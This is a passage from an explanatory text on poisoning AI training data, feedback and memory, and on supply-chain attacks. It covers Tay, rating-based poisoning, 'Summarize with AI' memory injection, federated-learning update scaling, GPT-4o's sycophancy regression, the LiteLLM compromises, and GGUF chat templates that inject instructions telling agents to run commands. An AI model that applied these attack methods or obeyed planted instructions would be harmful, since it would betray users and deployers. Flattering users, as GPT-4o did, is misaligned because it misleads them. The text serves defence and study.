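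Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%. Harmful answers meant to undo a model's safety training survived in 70%, but the accompanying trigger phrase survived in only 6.7%, which would leave most of those backdoors without a working trigger. False or slanted claims, such as that one company's products are better than another's, survived in 65.3%. Rewriting offers little protection against text whose meaning is harmful, because a good paraphrase preserves that meaning.

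This is why the researchers used slanted claims to test the effect on models. They pre-trained models of five sizes on data in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens were poison favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the attacker's favourite than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without poison did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows the increase in percentage points at the lowest and highest poison rates, before and after instruction tuning (further training on example conversations that teaches a model to answer requests).

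| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of rivals, the two or three points left in the largest model could be due to chance. Instruction tuning does not remove every kind of poisoning, since the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents survived similar training. A slanted opinion may be easier to remove because it has no trigger, so ordinary conversations can affect it directly.

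The column for 0.001% before tuning shows that the effect grows with model size. Larger models were trained on more text, so the same percentage meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This fits the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share. Even this lowest rate would be hard to reach for the largest model, because 520,000 tokens would take about 10,000 surviving comments, which would mean trying to post on nearly 8 million pages.

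### Poison in real crawls

Some people are already feeding bad data to crawlers on purpose. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that asks website owners to send faulty code and text to AI companies' crawlers. Its declared aim is to damage AI systems. Other site owners run "tarpits", programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of machine-generated pages to waste its time. These pages also fill the crawler's archive with nonsense.

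In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources in the first half of 2026: 14 from Poison Fountain, 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes and 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit. They then searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from earlier crawls, and found one Nepenthes page among 443 million documents. That is about the number expected, since the crawls they searched held 36 Nepenthes pages and FineWeb's filters let through about 3% of such pages.

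One page of nonsense will not harm a model, and Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the material. More worryingly, 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a public project for training code models, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code, even though human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, so somebody would first have to upload the poison there. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose passed, depending on the filters, which mostly rejected it for looking like technical documentation. In a rebuilt version of the blogger's tarpit, 91.9% of pages passed FineWeb's filters when paragraphs ended with a full stop and 16.4% when they did not.

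These filters measure whether a page looks like good writing, so they remove poisoned text only when it is badly written. Three poisoned datasets from earlier research, all known to work on models, passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean originals. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful training data can also pass filters that screen for harmful content.

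Filters that score whole pages are also weak against poisoned comments, because a 37-word comment barely changes a long article's score. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, pages with poisoned comments passed the filters almost as often as pages with their natural comments (5.5% against 7.2%). Having a language model repeatedly revise the poisoned comments in response to the filters' results did not significantly raise the pass rate, which suggests that the result depends mostly on the rest of the page.

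Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether the content is correct, for instance whether the functions a piece of code calls exist. This is hard to automate. They asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output and compared their answers with the human reviewers' verdicts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the reviewers, who scored 0.92 among themselves.

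### Hashes, snapshots and records of origin

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If a dataset's makers publish the hash of every image along with its link, a download program can discard any image that no longer matches. This would stop the expired-domain attack, provided the image was clean when the makers computed its hash. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them, but three other datasets released after the warning did not include them. Hashes also work only if download programs check them. Two older face datasets included hashes before the warning, but nearly all the popular download programs ignored them.

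But websites constantly resize and recompress their pictures, which changes the hashes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture whose hash matches the original's.

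Hashes don't stop malicious Wikipedia edits or comments, which are already on the page when the dataset's makers copy it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues propose preventing attackers from timing their edits to a snapshot. Volunteers took about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If the snapshot program visited articles in random order over 24 hours, a malicious edit would have to last much longer to be sure of inclusion, and the researchers estimate that this would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or about 90%, of articles. Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors reverse about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut what remains by a factor of five. Neither change would catch a subtle falsehood that no editor notices, and an attacker could target articles or languages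 with few editors.

Common Crawl has no editors to remove poisoned text. Carlini and colleagues raise the idea of trusting a piece of information only if it appears on many different sites. That would help against someone who controls a few domains, but a mass commenting campaign is designed to put the same claim on many sites.

Developers can instead limit what they take from each page. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, or filtering them separately. Removing comments would have blocked every injection in their study, but also a lot of genuine discussion. It would not affect Poison Fountain, whose output fills the whole page. The researchers also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls to flag pages with new comments. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast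 people can post and moderating posts. Each of these measures lowers the first number in the formula, and halving that number would double how many pages an attacker has to try.

Provenance records show where each item in a dataset came from and who has changed it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping these records in a cryptographically signed log that allows additions but no alterations. Such a log would not have kept out any of this poison, because a signature, like the fingerprint of a model file, shows only that nobody has changed the data since it was signed. The log would still expose an intruder who later tampers with the stored data, like the one who relabels the hospital's triage records.

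Recording the address each text came from also makes poisoned text easier to remove. Poison Fountain writes new text for every request, so a developer cannot find its output by searching for known passages. Zhang and colleagues had to identify it from the crawler's records of addresses, and a developer with similar records could remove everything from a known bad address. All three sources the researchers found in Common Crawl had been named openly on Reddit, so a block list of addresses named there would have caught them.

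The vendor of the hospital's triage assistant can use few of these safeguards on its base model, because it never sees the data that another company used for pre-training. The NSA guidance advises customers in that position to consider requiring a formal certificate that the model's training data contained no known compromised material, but the certificate would cover only poison that somebody has already found.

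## Tay and other systems that learn from their users

Poison on a web page reaches users only after a crawler copies the page and a developer trains a new model on it. An attacker can skip both steps if a system learns from its own users. The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later, after it had praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. The evidence suggests that most of its offensive tweets had a simpler cause than the usual explanation, which is that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist. The two explanations call for different safeguards.

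### Tay's sixteen hours

Tay imitated a 19-year-old American woman and chatted with people on Twitter and two messaging services. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft built it on anonymised public data and on material by professional comedians. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its replies to each user. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, quotes Microsoft's promise that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

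Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute. Microsoft deleted many of the worst and said on 24 March that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns". A day later Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised. He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted that Microsoft had overlooked this kind of attack. He did not say what vulnerability the attack had exploited, according to *Tay*, a BBC news report on the apology.

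On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft stopped it again.

### Dictation or learning

Tay had a command, "repeat after me", that made it post whatever a user typed next. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the blog of the researcher Russell Thomas, reconstructs how people found it. Users of the message board 4chan began baiting Tay at 11:00 on launch day and had little success for almost six hours. At about 16:50 one Twitter user came across the command, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. Thomas first wrote that Tay absorbed the dictated text and reused it in later conversations, but he withdrew this claim in an update because he had found no evidence for it.

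flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on a security blog, goes further. Its author examined tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that dictation was behind almost all of the offensive ones. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) is more cautious, despite its title. It attributes "many" of the nastiest tweets to copying and gives examples that nobody dictated. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

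Such answers are weak evidence that users had corrupted Tay. Thomas thinks this one looks like the output of a program clumsily combining phrases from a large body of text, which could happen on its first day. Within 15 hours Tay also called feminism a "cult" and said it loved feminism, which does not look like steady indoctrination. But Thomas had no access to Tay's code, so he could not rule out that Tay had learned something from its abusers.

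The account that Tay learned from its users has nevertheless entered the technical literature. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) list Tay as a poisoning attack in which training on past conversations tainted later ones. Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft, but they cite Microsoft's apology, which does not explain the mechanism. They also note that the users needed no special access to the system, which complicates any criminal case against those users. Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* also calls the incident data poisoning, although it mentions the repeat command.

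Commentators quickly proposed fixes. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond lists several, including a ban on learning from a single user and a ban on using newly learned material in public. Neither ban would have stopped users from dictating words to Tay unless Microsoft had also treated those words as newly learned. Removing the dictation command would have stopped this without slowing Tay down. A human moderator could have caught both dictated and learned abuse, but no one person can read 100 tweets a minute, so Tay would have had to reply much more slowly.

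Users can corrupt a chatbot that learns from them. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. He checked the logs and traced the problem to one abusive user. He left the bot running, and some months later it was much better but still occasionally made racist remarks.

### From a click to the next model

Today's large assistants generally do not adjust their weights during a conversation. They learn from users in rounds:

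1. The model answers a prompt, and the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. The company stores the prompt, the answer and the rating.
3. A training program adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give well-rated answers and less likely to give badly rated ones.
4. The company tests the new version and releases it to everyone.
5. Users rate the new version's answers, and these ratings go into the next round.

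A mistake in one round can therefore affect the data for the next. The EU AI Act addresses this danger with a rule on feedback loops.

A simple spam filter shows how a few accounts can exploit this. Suppose the filter has a million users. It gives each type of message a score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. Every week the provider moves the score a fifth of the way towards the share of votes that call the message spam:

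new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × share of spam votes

A fake invoice starts with a spam score of 0.9. It lands in junk folders, where only ten honest users a week vote on it, nine of them for "spam". A fraudster then has 15 accounts vote "not spam" every week. The share of spam votes falls from 9/10 to 9/25, or 0.36, and the score moves gradually toward that value.

| Week | Score | Drop since last week | Drop since the start |
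|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.792 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.086 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.069 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.581 | 0.055 | 0.319 |
| 5 | 0.537 | 0.044 | 0.363 |
| 6 | 0.502 | 0.035 | 0.398 |
| 7 | 0.473 | 0.028 | 0.427 |

In week 7 the filter starts delivering the invoice to everyone. The other users give no protection, because they never voted on this message.

Honest users do start voting once they see the fraudster's mail. If 100 of them respond and 90 vote "spam", the score climbs back to 0.535 a week later, so the fraudster gets about a week of deliveries. A chatbot that gives false answers may not recover like this, because people who ask a question often can't tell that the answer is wrong.

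### Poisoning through thumbs-up and thumbs-down

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can teach a model a falsehood by rating its answers, even though the model writes them and the attacker can only approve or disapprove. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one and downvotes the true one. The choice has to be random because the attacker can't upvote a falsehood the model never produces, and an upvote would teach the model little if it always produced the falsehood.

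Most of their experiments used a training method called KTO, which needs only single ratings. It measures how far training has shifted the model towards an answer y to a prompt x:

r = log( π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. For each rating, training tries to reduce the quantity

1 − σ( f·β·(r − z) )

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, β is a fixed setting and z measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one overall. An upvote therefore pushes r up and a downvote pushes it down. Whether the answer is true does not enter the formula.

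Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They tried to teach it three things:

- **An imaginary animal.** On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false claim that the animal exists 5% of the time before the attack and 65% after it. The attack was weaker, at 51%, when the poisoned prompts did not include the question that the attacker wanted the model to get wrong.
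- **False financial news.** The model chose made-up headlines 80.7% of the time, compared with 34% before.
- **Insecure code.** The model chose code that skips a check on a website's identity in 53% of multiple-choice questions, and wrote such code itself in 60% of open-ended tasks.

As in the 250-document experiment, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The model's scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed.

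The results are much weaker for open-ended questions. When asked simply what the imaginary animal was, the model went back to its original answer, even with 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to teach, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often. With DPO, another common training method, the figures were about 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. The researchers call these effects comparable to KTO's, but they seem weaker.

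These results come from laboratory tests on small open models. The researchers also tried their prompts on GPT-5, which produced the false option 43% of the time, but they could not train it. They do not know what safeguards commercial companies apply to feedback. The hospital's triage assistant may be more exposed than a general chatbot, because choosing among a few levels of urgency is closer to the multiple-choice tests than to free writing.

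### Stored memory

Many assistants also keep notes about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and add them to the model's input in later conversations. An attacker who gets a false note into this memory affects only one user, but the note works at once, without further training of the model. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, covers planting instructions in memory and in the earlier messages of a single conversation.

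Companies already plant instructions in AI assistants' memory to promote themselves. In February 2026 Microsoft reported on web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate these buttons. Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses and some in health and finance.

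These figures count attempts. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. Even a successful note might only lead the assistant to favour one brand of invoicing software. The risk is greater if a doctor's AI assistant has a note to trust a particular health site, especially one with a comment section, because the assistant might also trust strangers' comments.

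Microsoft's defences filter out known attack patterns and separate the user's instructions from outside text. The separation should help when a malicious instruction is hidden in a document. It is less suited to the buttons, because they put the request in the box where the user normally types. Microsoft also lets users see and delete what its Copilot assistant remembers, but this only helps users who think to check.

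A stricter design would ask the user before saving anything, record where each note came from, and let notes expire. It could also restrict memory to harmless preferences, such as tone, and refuse notes about which sources to trust. However, the assistant would adapt more slowly and interrupt more often, and people who see many confirmation boxes tend to approve them without reading.

### Federated learning

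In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one model without handing over their data. Suppose 100 hospitals want to train a shared triage model but may not share patient records. A central server sends them the current weights. Each hospital trains on its own records and returns only the resulting change to the weights, u, and the server averages the changes:

new weights = old weights + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀₀) / 100

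The server never sees the records, so it can't search them for false ones. An attacker who controls one hospital's computer doesn't need false records, because the computer can send any numbers. Late in training, when the honest changes are small, the attacker can work out the change they want, multiply it by 100 and send that. The server divides it by 100, which restores the intended change, and sends the altered model to every hospital.

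The server can prevent this by capping the size of each change. If no change exceeds c, a single hospital can move the weights by at most c/100 per round, so the attacker needs many rounds or more hospitals. The server can also use the median of the 100 values for each weight instead of their average, so that one extreme value can't dominate. A patient attacker may still manage to plant a backdoor, and the honest hospitals' clean records would do little to correct it.

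Both measures also slow honest learning. A hospital that treats an unusual disease will send an unusual change, which the server will shrink or ignore. Some systems also encrypt the changes so that the server sees only their total. This protects patients' privacy but makes it much harder to find which hospital is sending bad changes.

### Holding back and weighting feedback

A company that collects ratings centrally can inspect them before training. If it holds ratings for a month, reviewers have time to notice 15 accounts that always vote the same way on the same messages. But genuine corrections also arrive a month late, which is a serious problem for a spam filter that faces new tricks every day. The hospital's vendor retrains its assistant only every few months, so it could have a doctor check a sample of the nurses' marks with hardly any delay.

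Giving less weight to new accounts means an attacker needs more of them. In the spam example, if each of the fraudster's accounts counted for a fifth of a vote, the 15 accounts would be worth three votes. The share of spam votes would then be 9/13, and the score would settle at about 0.69, well above the threshold. To get the invoice through eventually, the fraudster would need 41 accounts instead of nine. But 41 is still not many, and an attacker can also buy old accounts or wait for new ones to age. The weighting also makes the filter respond more slowly to honest newcomers, who may be the first to see a new kind of spam.

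A hospital can do better because every account belongs to a known employee. It could limit how many marks each nurse contributes to a training round, so that one stolen account cannot supply a hundred of them.

### Release tests and rollback

Before each release, the provider can run the new version on a fixed set of examples and compare the results with those of an older version. The choice of older version matters. Suppose the spam filter's provider stops any release in which a known fraud's score has dropped by more than 0.15. The fake invoice's score never drops by more than 0.108 in a week, so every poisoned release passes if it is compared with the previous week's version. If each release is compared with the week 0 version instead, the week 2 release fails. Comparing with week 0 would also hold up a large, correct change until somebody had reviewed it.

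OpenAI learned how much such tests can miss in April 2025, when GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, began flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans after an update. Nobody had attacked the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

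The automated tests looked good, but none of them measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when its metrics look good, and to test some updates on volunteers first, both of which will delay some releases. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would change how it weights feedback to favour users' long-term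 satisfaction.

Rollback worked quickly because OpenAI had kept the old version and knew which update had caused the problem. Slow poisoning is harder to undo. If the spam filter's provider discovers the fraud in week 7, it has to return to the week 0 version to get a clean model, and it loses everything the filter has learned about other spam since then. It must also delete the fraudster's votes, or the next round of training will bring the problem back. The provider therefore needs to keep the old versions and a record of which accounts' ratings went into each one.

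## Hijacked updates: the LiteLLM attacks and malicious model files

A provider that tests its own releases carefully can still install a malicious update to software made by someone else. In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models. In November, a security researcher found five models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, whose files could lead users or AI agents to run harmful commands. All of these were supply-chain attacks, but a safeguard that would have stopped one would often not have affected the others.

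### Why attackers want a gateway

LiteLLM is a free gateway program that passes an application's requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a model on the company's own machines. Many teams run it themselves to manage budgets and logs in one place (Cornelißen 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). The gateway therefore has to store an access key for every provider, and anyone who copies a key can use that provider's models at the owner's expense.

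LiteLLM is also widely used. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* puts its lifetime downloads at more than 480 million, although the number of users is far smaller because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

If the vendor of the hospital's triage assistant uses LiteLLM, every patient's description and every urgency rating passes through the gateway. An attacker who controls the gateway's code could read the descriptions, or change "urgent" to "routine" on the way back, without tampering with the model. The attackers of 2026 seem to have been after credentials, and none of the reports describes altered answers, but their malware gave them enough access to alter answers.

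### From a leaked key to a signed release

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the October attack to a mistake their company made almost five months earlier. On 27 May LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform where AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. Staff soon noticed and overwrote the file. They listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

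The platform stored a token for GitHub, where the company keeps its code. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of logging in. This one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, had unrestricted permissions, and worked without a second login step. An intruder with the master key could copy the token and take control of all the company's code.

Most of the times below come from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). PyPI is the main public library of Python packages, and a Docker image is a program bundled with everything it needs to run.

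| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM publishes the master key by mistake |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the platform and copies the owner's GitHub token |
| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker uses LiteLLM's automated build system to steal two engineers' tokens |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections on the release pipeline and changes where it gets its code |
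| 11:39 | The pipeline starts publishing version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |

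The attacker first proposed a change to the release pipeline, the automated program that builds and publishes each new version, but could not get it approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule and pointed the pipeline at a copy of the project under the name "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI".

Publishing a release normally required an engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, because the company was shipping bug fixes more often than usual, it had relaxed this rule to let one engineer start a release and any other approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. They think the attacker used several accounts because this left less conspicuous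 records.

The malware started whenever any Python program started on the computer, even one that had nothing to do with LiteLLM, according to Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. It collected cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI development tools and the model providers' keys in LiteLLM's own database. It then sent everything to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes another component, which checked every hour for new code from the attacker and ran it. (Security companies call this a backdoor too, meaning a hidden way into a computer and not a hidden behaviour of a model.)

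The malicious version was on PyPI for about 1 hour 44 minutes, and the Docker images stayed up for about two and a half hours. Ten days later, Neely (2026) wrote in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed the malicious version. Even after the package was removed from PyPI, the owners of those systems still had to delete the malware and replace every credential it could have read.

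### What LiteLLM had fixed since March

The March attack began with Trivy, a free tool that checks software for known security flaws. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers added credential-stealing code to Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system installed the malicious code because it downloaded the newest Trivy every time it ran and, as JFrog found, did not check the download.

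On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI without using the company's pipeline. The company suspects that they used a maintainer's stolen account (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

A programming error led to the malware's discovery. Version 1.82.8 ran its malicious code whenever Python started, and that code started Python again, so copies kept multiplying. According to Snyk, one developer's computer ran out of memory as a result, and he traced the problem to LiteLLM. Without this error, the malware might well have stayed available for longer.

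*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that in forty minutes the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. Such pipelines can install the newest version of a package many times a day without anyone deciding to update.

LiteLLM stopped releasing for a week and, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, rebuilt its release pipeline from scratch. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists the main changes:

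- The company moved testing and publishing into separate repositories (project folders), so that malware in a testing tool could not easily reach the credentials for publishing.
- The pipeline stopped using a permanent password for PyPI and now gets a temporary credential.
- The company began signing its Docker images, and fixed the labels of published versions so that nobody could attach them to a different image later.

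These repairs were sensible and together would probably have stopped the March attack. In October the attacker didn't need a PyPI password or a signing key, because the owner's GitHub token gave them control of the program that used both. The company had secured its publishing credentials but left this token, which was permanent and could do everything the owner could, in an experimental tool. LiteLLM had published the key that led to the token, and that key still worked 136 days later.

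### Why a model file carries instructions

A model reads a conversation as one continuous stream of text, so developers who fine-tune a model for conversation insert markers that show where each speaker begins and ends. Different developers use different markers, and anyone who downloads a model has to use the markers it was trained with. The download therefore includes a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads.

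A template can also add its own text, such as a list of the tools an agent may use. The user doesn't see this text, and the model can't reliably tell it from a genuine instruction. Elliott (2026) points out in *The Program You Never Read* that the template runs on every prompt, yet people who check a downloaded model often inspect only the weights.

Düzgün (2026) describes real attacks of this kind in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, published by the security project Malspark. On 26 November he scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five, published by two accounts, that contained malicious files. The files used GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, which stores the template and the weights in a single file.

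The account Mir2k uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates. A Windows program that could steal passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam was hidden at the end of each file, past the point where software stops reading the model. On 26 November the account replaced both templates. The new ones contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if the user ran it. People who had downloaded the files earlier had the malware on their disks, but not the command that activates it.

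timdedid published three copies of a small model. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody has established what it did.

People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to Mir2k and 482 to timdedid. Düzgün's title counts each download as a victim, but one person can download a file several times, and merely loading these files did nothing. The number of infected computers is unknown.

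Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. The scan looked for malicious templates and for programs hidden at the end of a file, so the low rate is reassuring only about those two tricks. The scan did not test the weights for backdoors, which would be much harder to do for millions of models.

By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that one of the files was still available that day from Ollama, another site for sharing models.

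A malicious template gives a model hidden behaviour that is activated by a trigger, as a backdoor in the weights does, but the weights themselves can be clean. The methods Pallakonda and colleagues used to look for unusual weights would not detect it. A malicious template is much easier to fix, because the user can keep the model and replace the template.

### Which safeguards would have worked

The table shows whether each safeguard would have protected a customer who used it. "Waiting a week" means installing a new version only after it has been public for seven days.

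| Safeguard | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and hash | Yes, if pinned to an earlier version | Yes, if pinned to an earlier version | Only against Mir2k's later change |
| Signature check | Probably, but LiteLLM did not yet sign releases | No | Only if the customer accepts known developers alone |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Probably | No, LiteLLM already used them | No |
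| File format that cannot run code | No | No | Partly |
| Scanning | No, a scanner was the way in | Limited the damage | Only with a specialised scanner |
| Bill of materials | Only for cleaning up | Only for cleaning up | Only for cleaning up |
| Waiting a week | Yes | Yes | Yes for Mir2k, unclear for timdedid |

### Pinning and hashes

Pinning a component means specifying the exact version to install, so that a new release isn't installed until someone chooses it. In March this protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which pinned its components. In October some Docker users requested "latest" or "main-stable", labels that are designed to move to newer releases, and both briefly pointed to the malware.

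An attacker may be able to redirect a version label to different code. The attackers did this in March with existing labels in one of Trivy's repositories. Pinning to a hash prevents the switch, because a changed file no longer matches the hash. But pinning doesn't protect a customer if the file was already malicious when they recorded its hash, as would have happened to anyone who first recorded LiteLLM's hash at noon on 21 October.

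On Hugging Face, a customer who had pinned Mir2k's original upload would not have received the malicious template, but would still have had a file with a dormant Windows program inside. Hashes were more useful for tracing known malware. Cornelißen identified the copy on Ollama by its hash, even though it had a different name.

### Signed releases and models

To sign a release, the publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and customers check the code with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. Checking signatures would have helped in March, because the attackers bypassed the pipeline and could not easily have produced a valid one. LiteLLM (2026) admits that in October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so customers who checked the Docker image's signature would have found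 nothing wrong.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the attack. In November it switched to keyless signing, which uses the pipeline's verified identity in place of a stored key. This prevents key theft, but an attacker who controls the pipeline can still get a valid signature.

Build provenance, a signed record of how a release was made, might have worked better. LiteLLM announced it in the spring as a way for users to check that a release came from the company. If the record names the repository that supplied the code, a customer's software could have rejected "Berri-AI" automatically, but the release would have looked normal if the record names only the pipeline. Even with the repository named, a person reading the record could easily miss the extra hyphen.

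A developer can sign a model in the same way, but a signature from an unknown account is little evidence that the model is safe, since Mir2k could have signed its own files. The vendor of the triage assistant could accept only models signed by their original developers. That would have excluded all five malicious models, which their publishers advertised as "uncensored" or similar variants of other companies' work. It would also exclude many harmless models that volunteers have adapted or compressed.

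### Short-lived credentials

Temporary credentials give a thief little time to use them, but LiteLLM made the mistake of using them only for the last step of publishing. If the GitHub token had expired after an hour and had allowed the platform's agents only to propose changes, the attacker could not have used it to take over the releases 11 days later. Revoking the leaked master key in May would have blocked this route altogether.

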